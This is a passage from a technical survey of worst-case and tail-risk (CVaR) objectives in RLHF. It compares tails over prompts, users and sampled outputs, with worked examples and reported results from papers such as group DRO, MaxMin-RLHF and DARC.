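*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a prompt tail. Its method sorts prompts into bins by how often at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and updates the bins as the model improves. A bin's weight grows exponentially with its recent average loss. For three sizes of the Qwen3 model, the share of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight tries rose by 5 to 7 points, including from 56.3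 to 63.7 per cent for the middle size. In a smaller study, single-try accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent.

### When the tail changes the best policy

For an unrestricted policy, the effect of the prompt tail depends on where the KL penalty sits.

Suppose first that it sits inside the tail, as in Mandal and colleagues' policy objective. Write V(x, π) for a prompt's average reward minus its penalty:

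V(x, π) = E[ r | x ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

The objective is the minimum over q of E[ q(x) · V(x, π) ]. The ordinary RLHF solution, π_ref · exp(r/β) / C(x), gives every prompt the highest possible V. Since the weights q(x) are never negative, no other policy can do better under any weights, including the worst ones, so the ordinary solution is still optimal. This argument works for total variation, CVaR and any other rule that only changes the proportions of prompts.

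Other policies may be equally good. If the opponent gives an easy prompt zero weight, the policy's outputs on that prompt can change without affecting the objective, as long as the prompt stays out of the tail.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a similar result for a worst case over possible reward models. With an unrestricted policy, their problem splits into one problem per prompt. They add that a real language model can't solve each one separately because it uses the same parameters for every prompt.

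With the penalty inside, the prompt tail can change the best policy only through such limits. Suppose 90 per cent of prompts need a short answer and 10 per cent need a long one, and a small network cannot tell them apart. The right length scores 1, the wrong length scores 0, and the KL penalty is negligible. Training on the average produces short answers to every prompt, with a mean score of 0.9 and a prompt tail of 0 at α = 0.1. Training on the tail produces short and long answers half the time each, so every prompt averages 0.5. A larger network that could tell the prompts apart would score 1 on both kinds under either objective.

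Now put the penalty outside the tail:

The objective is CVaR over x of E[ r | x ] − β · E over x of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ), where x is a prompt and E[ r | x ] is the reward averaged over the outputs sampled for that prompt.

The opponent's weights now multiply the reward but not the penalty. For fixed weights, each prompt poses the ordinary RLHF problem with reward q(x) · r, so the solution is

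π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( q(x) · r(x, y) / β ) / C(x),

where C(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so choosing the weights before the policy gives the same answer as choosing them after. The ordering error that Hau and colleagues found for the pooled tail does not arise.

A prompt with the maximum weight of 1/α is optimized as if its penalty coefficient were α · β instead of β. At α = 0.1, its outputs can move as far from the reference as they would with one tenth of the penalty. For a prompt with zero weight, the policy returns to the reference, because any change would incur a penalty without improving the tail.

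In an example with β = 1 and α = 0.1, each prompt has two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. The bad output always scores 0. The good output scores 0.2 on the hardest 10 per cent of prompts and 1 on the others. The hard prompts fill the tail exactly, so they get a weight of 10 and the others get 0.

| Policy | Probability of good output, hard prompts | Probability of good output, easy prompts | Prompt tail | Mean score |
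|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RLHF, also optimal with the penalty inside | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Prompt tail with the penalty outside | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Raising the prompt tail by 0.07 lowers the mean by 0.20. The full objective, including the penalty, is 0.14 for the tail policy, 0.10 for the reference and 0.01 for ordinary RLHF. By this standard, ordinary RLHF is worse than no training, because almost all of its penalty comes from easy prompts outside the tail.

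Weights between 0 and 1/α occur when prompts tie at the edge of the tail. If only 5 per cent of prompts were hard, they would fill half the tail, and the easy prompts would share the other half. Each easy prompt would have a weight of about 0.53, and its probability of the good output would be 0.63, between the probabilities under the reference and under ordinary RLHF.

The position of the penalty can change between a formula and the code that implements it. Panaganti and colleagues include the KL penalty in each prompt's loss, which puts it inside the worst case. But their update multiplies only the advantages by the weights and leaves the penalty unweighted, as if it were outside. Their weights never reach zero, so the policy on easy prompts does not return all the way to the reference. For the same average weight, though, the update still favours the upweighted prompts at the expense of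 the others, even in a network with unlimited capacity.

### Prompts with no good answer

A prompt may score low because no answer to it could score well. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts ask for next week's lottery numbers and score 0 whatever the model replies. At α = 0.1, these prompts make up the whole tail. With the penalty outside, the exponent q(x) · r(x, y) / β is zero everywhere, because the reward r(x, y) is zero for the lottery prompts and the weight q(x) is zero for the rest. The best policy is then the reference policy, so training can't improve on it.

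A prompt can also score low because of an arbitrary offset in its rewards. Rafailov and colleagues' proof implies that comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine that prompt's overall level of reward. Adding 5 to every reward for legal questions would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could take all legal questions out of the tail. Mandal and colleagues' policy step ranks prompts by this kind of reward, so its choice of hard prompts depends partly on offsets that the data do not determine. The robust reward model does not fix this, because its loss also uses only differences between answers to the same prompt.

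One remedy is to rank prompts by regret, the gap between the best score available for a prompt and the policy's average score on it. The lottery prompts then have a regret of zero and stay out of the tail. The subtraction cancels any offset shared by all answers to a prompt.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose this measure for supervised learning. They show that ordinary robust training tends to focus on the noisiest distribution, where no model could predict well. In their example, one distribution has no noise and the other is a fair coin, for which the expected squared error cannot go below 0.25. Minimising the worst loss leaves a worst-case regret of 0.21, and minimising the worst regret reduces it to 0.03. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the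 method as subtracting each distribution's intrinsic difficulty, so the remaining losses are easier to compare.

Defining the tail by regret reverses the result in the example with two outputs per prompt. A hard prompt can have a regret of at most 0.2, while an easy one starts at 0.5 under the reference policy. The easy prompts therefore make up the tail, and the probability of a good output rises to 0.75 on them but stays at 0.50 on the hard prompts. The mean score is 0.69, slightly above that of ordinary RLHF.

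Whether this is an improvement depends on why the hard prompts had a range of only 0.2. If a good answer to them really is worth little, minimising regret puts the effort in the right place. But if the scorer uses a narrow range for medical questions, for example, those questions now get too little attention. Subtracting a baseline corrects for differences in zero point but not in scale. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which minimising the worst loss is arguably the better choice.

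The baseline has to be the best available score. If it were the reference policy's average, which is easy to estimate, the tail would contain the prompts that have improved least, and the lottery prompts would fill it again because they cannot improve at all. The best available score is hard to know for a language model because the model can produce an enormous number of outputs. If eight samples all fail a mathematics problem, the problem may be impossible, in which case regret is zero, or the model may not be good enough yet, in which case regret is large.

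Wang and colleagues use regret in RLHF to handle uncertainty about the reward model. They compare the policy with the best policy for each plausible reward model, and train against the reward model with the largest gap. On a separate, more trusted reward model, their method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the version that guarded against the lowest score. This is evidence that a worst case measured in raw scores can be too pessimistic, but they did not test regret across prompts.

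Some training algorithms partly avoid impossible prompts without a regret term. Panaganti and colleagues build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and measures each answer's advantage relative to their average. If all the answers fail, every advantage is zero, and a large weight on the prompt does not change that. The advantages for any prompt also average to zero, so at the start of an update the loss that sets the weights contains only the KL penalty, even for a prompt the model always fails. This may explain why, later in training, the weights were highest for prompts where at least one of eight answers was correct about 60 to 90 per cent of the time. A tail ranked by score would have put the most weight on prompts the model never solved.

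### Reweighting in large networks

A network large enough to fit every training example resembles an unrestricted policy, so reweighting may have no effect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this problem in image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). One task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up fewer than 1 per cent of the training images.

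With the usual settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified almost every training image correctly. The loss was close to zero for every group, which left group DRO little loss to reweight. On new images, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1 per cent with either method. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large network weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was then 86.7 per cent with group DRO and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. When they stopped training early, it was 88.3 per cent with group DRO and 25.0 per cent with ordinary training.

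The derivation for RLHF helps explain these results. The penalty on network weights is outside the worst case, like a KL penalty that the opponent cannot reweight. Fitting examples well increases this penalty, so the choice of group affects which examples the network fits.

Later theory supports the finding about long training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) compares reweighting with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means training on the average loss. It proves that the two lead to nearly the same model for very wide networks and for linear models with more parameters than data, even if the weights change during training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) discusses how weights can still help early in training, before the two methods converge.

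Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which loss weights affected larger networks less than smaller ones. But in *STaR-DRO* (2026), which fine-tunes language models for structured prediction, standard group DRO improved a model with 70 billion parameters and made three smaller Llama models worse, by about 1.9 points on the main accuracy measure. The paper's explanation is that noisy weights destabilise small models more. Group DRO can also be slow. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets, but often needed several hundred passes through the data to converge.

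RLHF usually stops long before that. Mandal and colleagues trained their PPO policies for one pass over 5,000 prompts, so their weighting could affect the result even if it would have made no difference after very long training. But an improvement from a short run may not carry over to new prompts. In Sagawa and colleagues' task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, the smallest group had only 56 training images. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy for that group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Rare kinds of prompt may have the same problem, since a large weight makes the few available examples count more without adding new ones.

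## The tail over users: neglected groups

When the worst case includes the KL penalty, taking the tail over prompts does not change the best unrestricted policy, because that policy already answers each prompt as well as it can. Taking the tail over users still changes it, because two people who want different things may type the same prompt. The policy has to answer both from one distribution, so a gain for one can be a loss for the other.

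### One question, three answers

Suppose users ask what to plant in May. Answer a is a spring planting list, which suits the 90 per cent of users who live in the northern hemisphere. They give it a score of 1 and give answer b, an autumn list, a score of 0. The 10 per cent in the southern hemisphere reverse these scores. Answer c is a general guide with no dates, and everyone scores it 0.4.

Answer a has the highest average score, 0.9, so training on the average produces a every time. The southern gardeners then always score 0.

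The user tail averages each user's scores over the policy's outputs before ranking the users. At α = 0.1, the best policy outputs a or b with equal probability, which gives every user an average score of 0.5. No policy can do better, because the average scores of the two groups never add up to more than 1.

The result is different if the developer ranks the users separately for each output and averages over outputs afterwards:

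E over y of { CVaR over u of r(x, u, y) }.

The worst 10 per cent of users score both a and b at 0, and c at 0.4, so the best policy now always gives the general guide.

A KL penalty softens these choices without removing the differences. For fixed weights w(u) on the users, the user tail becomes an ordinary RLHF problem whose reward is the weighted average of users' scores, so the solution is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( E over u of [ w(u) · r(x, u, y) ] / β ) / C(x).

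In the prompt tail, a prompt's weight multiplied all its rewards by the same factor. Here the weights can change which answer has the highest reward. The opponent raises the southern gardeners' share from 10 to 50 per cent, which gives both a and b a weighted reward of 0.5. The table shows the best policies for β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Objective | Probability of a, b, c | Northern average | Southern average |
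|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.99, 0.00, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| User tail | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tail over users for each output | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Putting the penalty inside or outside the user tail makes no difference here, because all users send the same prompt and so get the same penalty.

A wider tail protects the southern gardeners less. The opponent can raise their share to at most 0.1/α, which falls below half once α exceeds 0.2. Above that value, the best policy for the user tail without the penalty is to give output a every time. When the developer ranks users for each output, the switch from c to a happens at a slightly lower value, α = 1/6.

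### Fairness before and after the coin lands

Welfare economists distinguish between fairness before a lottery, which means everyone has the same prospects, and fairness after it, which means everyone gets the same result. The coin toss between planting lists is fair only in the first sense. The general guide, which nobody likes much, is fair in both.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued for fairness before the outcome is known, in a comment on John Harsanyi's argument that society should maximise the sum of people's expected utilities. Suppose two people want one indivisible benefit. Giving it to the first person for certain and tossing a coin for it produce the same expected total. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. The user tail matches Diamond's ranking, scoring the coin toss 0.5 and the certain gift 0. The tail taken for each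 output scores both options 0, because one person ends up with nothing however the coin lands.

For a language model, the choice depends partly on how often people ask. A gardener who asks every month will get a useful list about half the time, and can ask again after a bad one. But if someone asks for the emergency telephone number without naming a country, a good average over many attempts is no help. An answer that lists several numbers, like the general guide, is safer. The coin toss's average also hides the fact that, on any one request, half of all gardeners get a useless list, compared with a tenth when everyone gets *a*.

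### Groups the policy can see

The conflict disappears if the southern gardener mentions living in Melbourne, because the policy can then give each group its own list and everyone scores 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, generalize this example to two equally common types of user with opposite tastes. Any fixed distribution over answers scores 0.5 on average, while a policy that sees each user's type can reach 1.

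A group is visible if the prompt indicates it, for example through the user's language, a stated identity or a stored profile. Each combination of request and group is then a separate prompt, and the tail over groups is a kind of prompt tail. The model has to compromise between groups on the same prompt only if the groups are hidden.

The best-known method for visible groups comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They abbreviate it to GRPO, but it has no connection with group relative policy optimisation. The method adds a group label or description to each prompt and then minimises the highest DPO loss of any group g:

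min over π of max over g of E over g's comparisons of [ −log σ( β · h ) ],

h = log( π(y⁺ | x, g) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, g) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, g) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, g) ).

The loss is high when the policy's probabilities predict the group's preferences badly. Training repeats three steps:

1. draw a group in proportion to its amount of data, and draw one of its comparisons;
2. multiply the group's weight by an exponential of the loss on that comparison, then rescale all the weights to add up to one;
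3. take a gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Steps 2 and 3 also divide by the group's share of the data, because step 1 rarely draws a small group. Over time, weight builds up on the groups with the highest losses.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the worst case is taken over reward minus penalty, the best policy is the ordinary RLHF solution. This matches the result for the prompt tail. Any benefit from their method must therefore come from a real network's limits, limited data or short training.

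They found such benefits in two experiments. The first used two synthetic groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, reweighting the data by group size produced much of the improvement. When they were equally large but one was harder to learn, reweighting by size didn't help, but the robust method still did.

The second experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train the open model Gemma-2B. Each country's most popular option counted as the preferred answer, and a random other option counted as the rejected one. Over five runs, a variant of the method with a squared loss lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. It gave most of the weight to two countries, apparently Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a neglected group need not be a small one. The model had ranked answers from these two countries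 worst before preference training.

Because the experiment used each country's most popular answer, it could not protect people who disagreed with most others in their country. Ramesh and colleagues also report that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that optimizing strictly for the worst case can lower average performance.

Real users belong to several groups at once. A retired coffee expert who works from home may share some tastes with each of three groups, but receives only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, most with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one distribution and one weight per group. For each user, they mix the distributions of that user's groups and update all of those groups from the user's single comparison. The data required grows only with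 the logarithm of the number of groups, and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share.

Success is measured by distortion, which is the average score a group would get from the single distribution that suits it best, divided by the average it actually gets. The guarantee covers every group at once, but it is limited because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. If people choose the better of two answers 73 per cent of the time when it is worth one full point more, the guaranteed ratio approaches 1.08 with enough data. If they choose it 98 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 2.07, because near-certain choices reveal even less about strength of feeling.

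In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with a standard method that learns one distribution for everyone. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so the standard method left some group worse off than no learning would have.

### Groups the policy cannot see

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) deals with hidden groups. It first shows that when labellers disagree, a single reward model fits a mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. One test varied the ratio of two groups with different tastes. At 1:1, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4 per cent accuracy. At 10:1, that fell to 42.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8 to 71.6 per cent.

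Their remedy fits one reward model per group. If nobody has labelled the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each labeller to the model that best explains their choices, refits the models and repeats. The policy then maximises

min over u of E[ r(x, u, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where u is a group. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and applies a PPO update with that group's reward model. It averages over outputs before comparing groups, so for the gardeners it would aim at the coin toss.

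In a first experiment with the small model GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A single review could please both groups because each was almost indifferent to what the other wanted.

A larger experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing labellers from three pairs of groups. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

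| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on data from an even split of labellers, so the 1:1 row is a fairer comparison than the last row, where the contrast is large. MaxMin-RLHF improved on the 1:1 results for all six groups, mostly by 1 to 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts.

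MaxMin-RLHF also serves a minority worse as its share shrinks, a weakness that an even split does not reveal. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20 per cent, the same as in the original experiment. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate, and training then optimises the policy for the wrong target.

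Mukherjee and colleagues let the groups share part of the reward model. One layer, trained on every group's comparisons, scores an answer on a few general traits. Each group has its own weights for those traits, so a small group's data only has to determine a few weights. They report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than MaxMin-RLHF's, with the clearest gains for small minorities. The method should work less well for a group that cares about a trait no other group cares about, because the shared layer could learn that trait only from that group's few comparisons.

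### From the worst group to a tail

Training on the worst group is a special case of the user tail. If α is no larger than the worst-off group's share of users, that group can fill the whole tail, and the user tail equals the group's average score. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines CVaR over subgroups using the weight form of CVaR.

Suppose three groups make up 5, 25 and 70 per cent of users and have average scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The worst group's score is 0.2, and so is the average over the user tail at α = 0.05. At α = 0.1 the tail also includes some of the middle group, and its average rises to 0.35. At α = 0.3 the average is 0.45. A larger α prevents one tiny group from determining the objective. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) relaxes the usual test for the largest gap between groups in a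 similar way.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that maximising the average score can favour sacrificing a small group. Suppose a change raises most users' scores by some amount and lowers the scores of a badly served fraction ε by the same amount. The average improves whenever ε is below one half, while the lowest score gets worse. By the same arithmetic, CVaR over the worst-off fraction α improves only when α exceeds 2ε. If the group contains 10 per cent of users, the change lowers CVaR for a tail of 15 per cent and raises it for a tail of 25 per cent.

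### Whether one person's 0.4 equals another's

A tail over users requires scores that are comparable between people, and preference data does not provide them. As with prompts, comparisons leave an arbitrary offset in each person's rewards. Adding 5 to all the southern gardeners' scores would take them out of the tail and change the best policy from the coin toss to always giving *a*. It would not change which policy has the highest average score. MaxMin-RLHF learns its rewards from comparisons, so which group it treats as worst off depends partly on these offsets.

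Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this problem into a general argument against the max-min objective. They look for ways of combining users' rewards that give the same ranking of answers for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, do this. They recommend the plain average across user types.

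Their result applies only to comparisons. If users give ratings on a fixed scale, the offsets are no longer arbitrary, although some people may use only the bottom of the scale. Suppose the southern gardeners rate harshly, giving their favourite list 0.2 and the general guide 0.08. The best policy then depends on how the developer decides who is worst off.

| Measure of who is worst off | Probability of a | Probability of b |
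|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Regret: the group's best possible score minus its average score | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Average score as a share of the group's best possible score | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With raw scores, a tenth of users can impose an autumn list on five requests out of six by rating harshly, whereas harsh ratings put them at a disadvantage if the objective uses regret. Brodkey and colleagues' distortion uses the ratio in the last row, which corrects for a narrow scale but assumes that each group's best answer is equally valuable to it. If the southern gardeners are in fact nearly indifferent between the lists, this assumption gives them too much influence.

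The average also has a practical problem, because Shirali and colleagues prove that the average reward across types of user cannot be determined from anonymous comparisons. DPO in effect ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers them to a random alternative. In one of their examples, three equally common types of reader judge summaries. The first type scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short. The third scores medium ones 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but DPO favours medium ones.

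Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and treat it as a flaw. Optimizing the user tail at α = 1/3 would also lead to medium summaries, because they give every reader a score of 1, while any mixture of long and short summaries gives the third type of reader a score of 0. So a compromise answer from a trained model does not prove that the training protected anyone.

### Groups nobody has labelled

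Developers often have scores with no record of who gave them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that developers can still guarantee a minimum average score for every sufficiently large group. In terms of CVaR, the average of the lowest fraction α of all scores is a lower bound on the average score of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of cases.

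This follows from CVaR's guarantee for when the proportions of cases change. Averaging over only a group with share p of the cases multiplies the weight of each of its cases by 1/p and gives all other cases zero weight. If p is at least α, these weights stay within CVaR's limit of 1/α. A pooled tail average of 0.7 at α = 0.1 therefore means that every group with at least a tenth of the cases averages 0.7 or more, even if nobody has identified it as a group.

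Hashimoto and colleagues prove their version under a different limit, on the average squared distance of the weights from 1. Their training method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it.

The main worry was a feedback loop. A speech recogniser that transcribes an accent badly loses users who have it, so the next version is trained on less of their speech and transcribes it even worse. In a simulation that began with two equally large groups, ordinary training had almost eliminated one after 500 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy for that group at about 80 per cent.

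Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion with tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid workers retyped tweets with one of ten systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other group. Comments suggested that people especially valued correct completion of slang, which the training loss did not measure.

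The guarantee can be very loose. It is tightest when everyone in a group has similar scores, so that the lowest scores all come from the neglected group. Suppose the neglected group is 10 per cent of users and always scores 0.6. The other 90 per cent usually score 1, but one in nine of their requests fails at random and scores 0. Those failures make up exactly 10 per cent of cases, so they fill the pooled tail at α = 0.1, and its value is 0. The tail includes none of the neglected users, so raising their score from 0.6 to 0.9 would not change its value.

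For pass/fail scores, the pooled tail depends only on the overall failure rate, so it contains no information about groups, as the comparison of models A, B and C showed. The problem is worse for language models because sampling adds failures that could happen to any user.

Inferring groups from the scores may not find neglected people either. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier to split sampled conversations into two groups with returns as different as possible, then penalises the policy for the gap. The scores come from a reward model that has already merged the labellers' judgements, so the split separates easy conversations from hard ones. Southern gardeners could not appear as a group, because the reward model gives their autumn list a low score for every user.

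### Choosing an answer by its spread across raters

*DARC* applies the idea to a model that is already trained. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have the model produce several candidate answers to a prompt, collect ratings R of each candidate from several people, and select the one with the highest

V = −(1/k) · log E[ exp( −k · R ) ].

The average runs over raters, and k sets the degree of caution. When k is close to zero, V is the ordinary average rating, and when k is very large, V approaches the lowest rating. Zou and colleagues show that V is also the result of a game against an opponent who reweights the raters. CVaR caps the opponent's weights, while this game instead applies a KL penalty for changing them.

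*DARC* selects a single answer, so it cannot choose the coin toss for the gardeners. It gives c a value of 0.4 for every k. The value of a is 0.84 at k = 1 and 0.38 at k = 6, and the choice switches from a to c at about k = 5.7. One variant, DARC-ε, picks the candidate whose ratings have the smallest standard deviation among those whose V is close to the best.

Zou and colleagues collected ratings from several people on MT-Bench prompts, and used separate raters for selection and evaluation. The baseline chose the candidate with the highest estimated average. The CVaR column covers the worst 10 per cent of prompts, not of raters.

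| Prompts and method | Average rating | Spread across raters | CVaR over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All: DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All: DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth: baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth: DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most disputed fifth: DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The rise in the average is surprising because a cautious rule gives up some average score for a smaller spread, so it could not beat the baseline's average if the baseline used each candidate's true average. The baseline uses only estimates, and the candidate with the highest estimate is often one whose ratings were high by chance. Zou and colleagues point out that candidates with a small spread are easier to judge from a few ratings. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better estimates, not from protecting people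 with unusual tastes.

In most applications, it isn't practical to have several people rate every candidate, so Zou and colleagues use a reward model instead. They rewrite each candidate several times without changing its style, score every version, and treat the variation in scores as a measure of disagreement. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers on MT-Bench, DARC-ε reduced the estimated disagreement from 6.50 to 5.29, while the average reward fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46.

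Across prompts, the substitute had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among human raters, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts it marked as most disputed, 64 were also among the 100 that people disputed most, compared with 20 expected by chance. This is good evidence that it can find disputed prompts. But *DARC* has to compare candidate answers to the same prompt, and the correlation used only one per prompt.

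The two quantities also measure different things. Rewriting an answer tests how sensitive a reward model is to wording. A spring planting list written for the northern hemisphere could score about the same in every wording and still be useless to someone in Melbourne. Zou and colleagues describe the substitute as a way to screen prompts for human checking, not a calibrated measure of disagreement.

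### Noise, disagreement and vetoes

A low rating may come from a user with different needs or from a bored user who clicked the wrong button, and tail objectives give extra weight to both. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR does the same for a case that is in the tail only because somebody falsified a comparison.

Repeated ratings from the same people help to separate mistakes from lasting needs, because only the mistakes average out. Suppose every rater likes an answer but clicks the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. With one rating each, the worst tenth of raters average 0, the same as the southern gardeners with answer a. With 20 ratings each, the worst tenth average about 0.77, while southern gardeners would still average close to 0. This averaging benefits the user tail but not the pooled tail.

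Another remedy is to discard the most extreme losses before computing the tail. DORO, one of the robust training methods compared in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), does this. Discarding these losses would also discard any real group small enough to fit into the discarded share. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's false data can look just like a minority, and they leave open whether one method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

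Even a real disagreement may not deserve so much weight. Always giving the general guide raises the southern gardeners' score from 0 to 0.4 but lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.4, so the average drops from 0.9 to 0.4. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their approach to John Rawls's principle that a society should do as much as possible for its worst-off group, and accept that the criticisms of Rawls also apply to it. One is that the principle is extremely averse to risk. Another, from Harsanyi, is that adding up utilities already favours the badly off if each extra benefit matters less to people who have more. *DARC* is closer to Harsanyi's position, since maximising V is the same as maximising the average of a utility with diminishing returns.

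The tail's width limits how much a group can count, so CVaR does not give every minority a veto. The southern gardeners, for example, no longer change the best policy for the user tail once α exceeds 0.2. The strength of a group's preferences can matter as much as the group's size. *MixDPO* (2026) argues that in ordinary preference training, common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. A developer could accept this argument and still reject the southern gardeners' claim if the gardeners were nearly indifferent between the lists.

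Scores also don't indicate whether a complaint is reasonable. Suppose 10 per cent of users score a correct answer about the shape of the Earth at 0 because they believe it is flat, and everyone scores an evasive answer at 0.4. These numbers match the gardeners', so the user tail at α = 0.1 again favours a coin toss, here between the truth and a falsehood. The tail taken for each output favours evasion. Shirali and colleagues suggest that truth and safety can be reasons to give everyone the same answer whatever their preferences. A developer who agrees has to apply that judgement before computing the tail, for example by scoring factual questions for accuracy and using people's ratings only for matters of taste.

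## The tail over sampled outputs: rare bad samples

The policy creates the randomness in its outputs, whereas prompts and users come from outside it. If every answer has a fixed score and there is no KL penalty, always giving the highest-scoring answer to each prompt maximises both the average and the output tail, because every output gets the top score for its prompt. The output tail therefore never gives a reason to randomise, whereas the user tail could favour a coin toss between two planting lists.

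The average and the output tail therefore conflict only if something stops the policy from settling on one answer. The KL penalty does this, because a policy that always gives the same answer has usually moved far from the reference. Limited training does too. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when that answer is sampled, so rare errors can persist for a long time. Developers may also want variety. A parent who asks for a bedtime story every evening wants a different one each time, and a model that varies its stories will occasionally produce a frightening one.

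### The penalty outside the tail

For a single prompt x, the objective with the penalty outside the tail is

CVaR over y of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ),

where r(x, y) is users' average judgement of output y. The threshold form of CVaR turns this into an ordinary RLHF problem. For a fixed threshold η, every output that scores η or more gets a reward of zero, and every other output gets minus its shortfall divided by α. The solution is

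π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( −(η − r(x, y))+ / (αβ) ) / C(x).

The best threshold is an α-quantile of the trained policy's scores. Unlike in the pooled tail, each prompt has its own threshold, so an unrestricted policy can be optimized separately for each prompt.

Below the threshold, a difference in score counts 1/α times as much as in ordinary RLHF, or 20 times as much at α = 0.05. Above the threshold, differences in score do not count, and outputs keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

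The painkiller question shows both effects. An answer that gives the right dose and explains how to measure it scores 1. The right dose without an explanation scores 0.5, and a dose with a misplaced decimal point scores −1. The reference policy gives these answers 20, 79 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively. The results below use β = 1 and α = 0.05.

| Policy | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score −1 | Mean | Output tail | Mean minus KL penalty |
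|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
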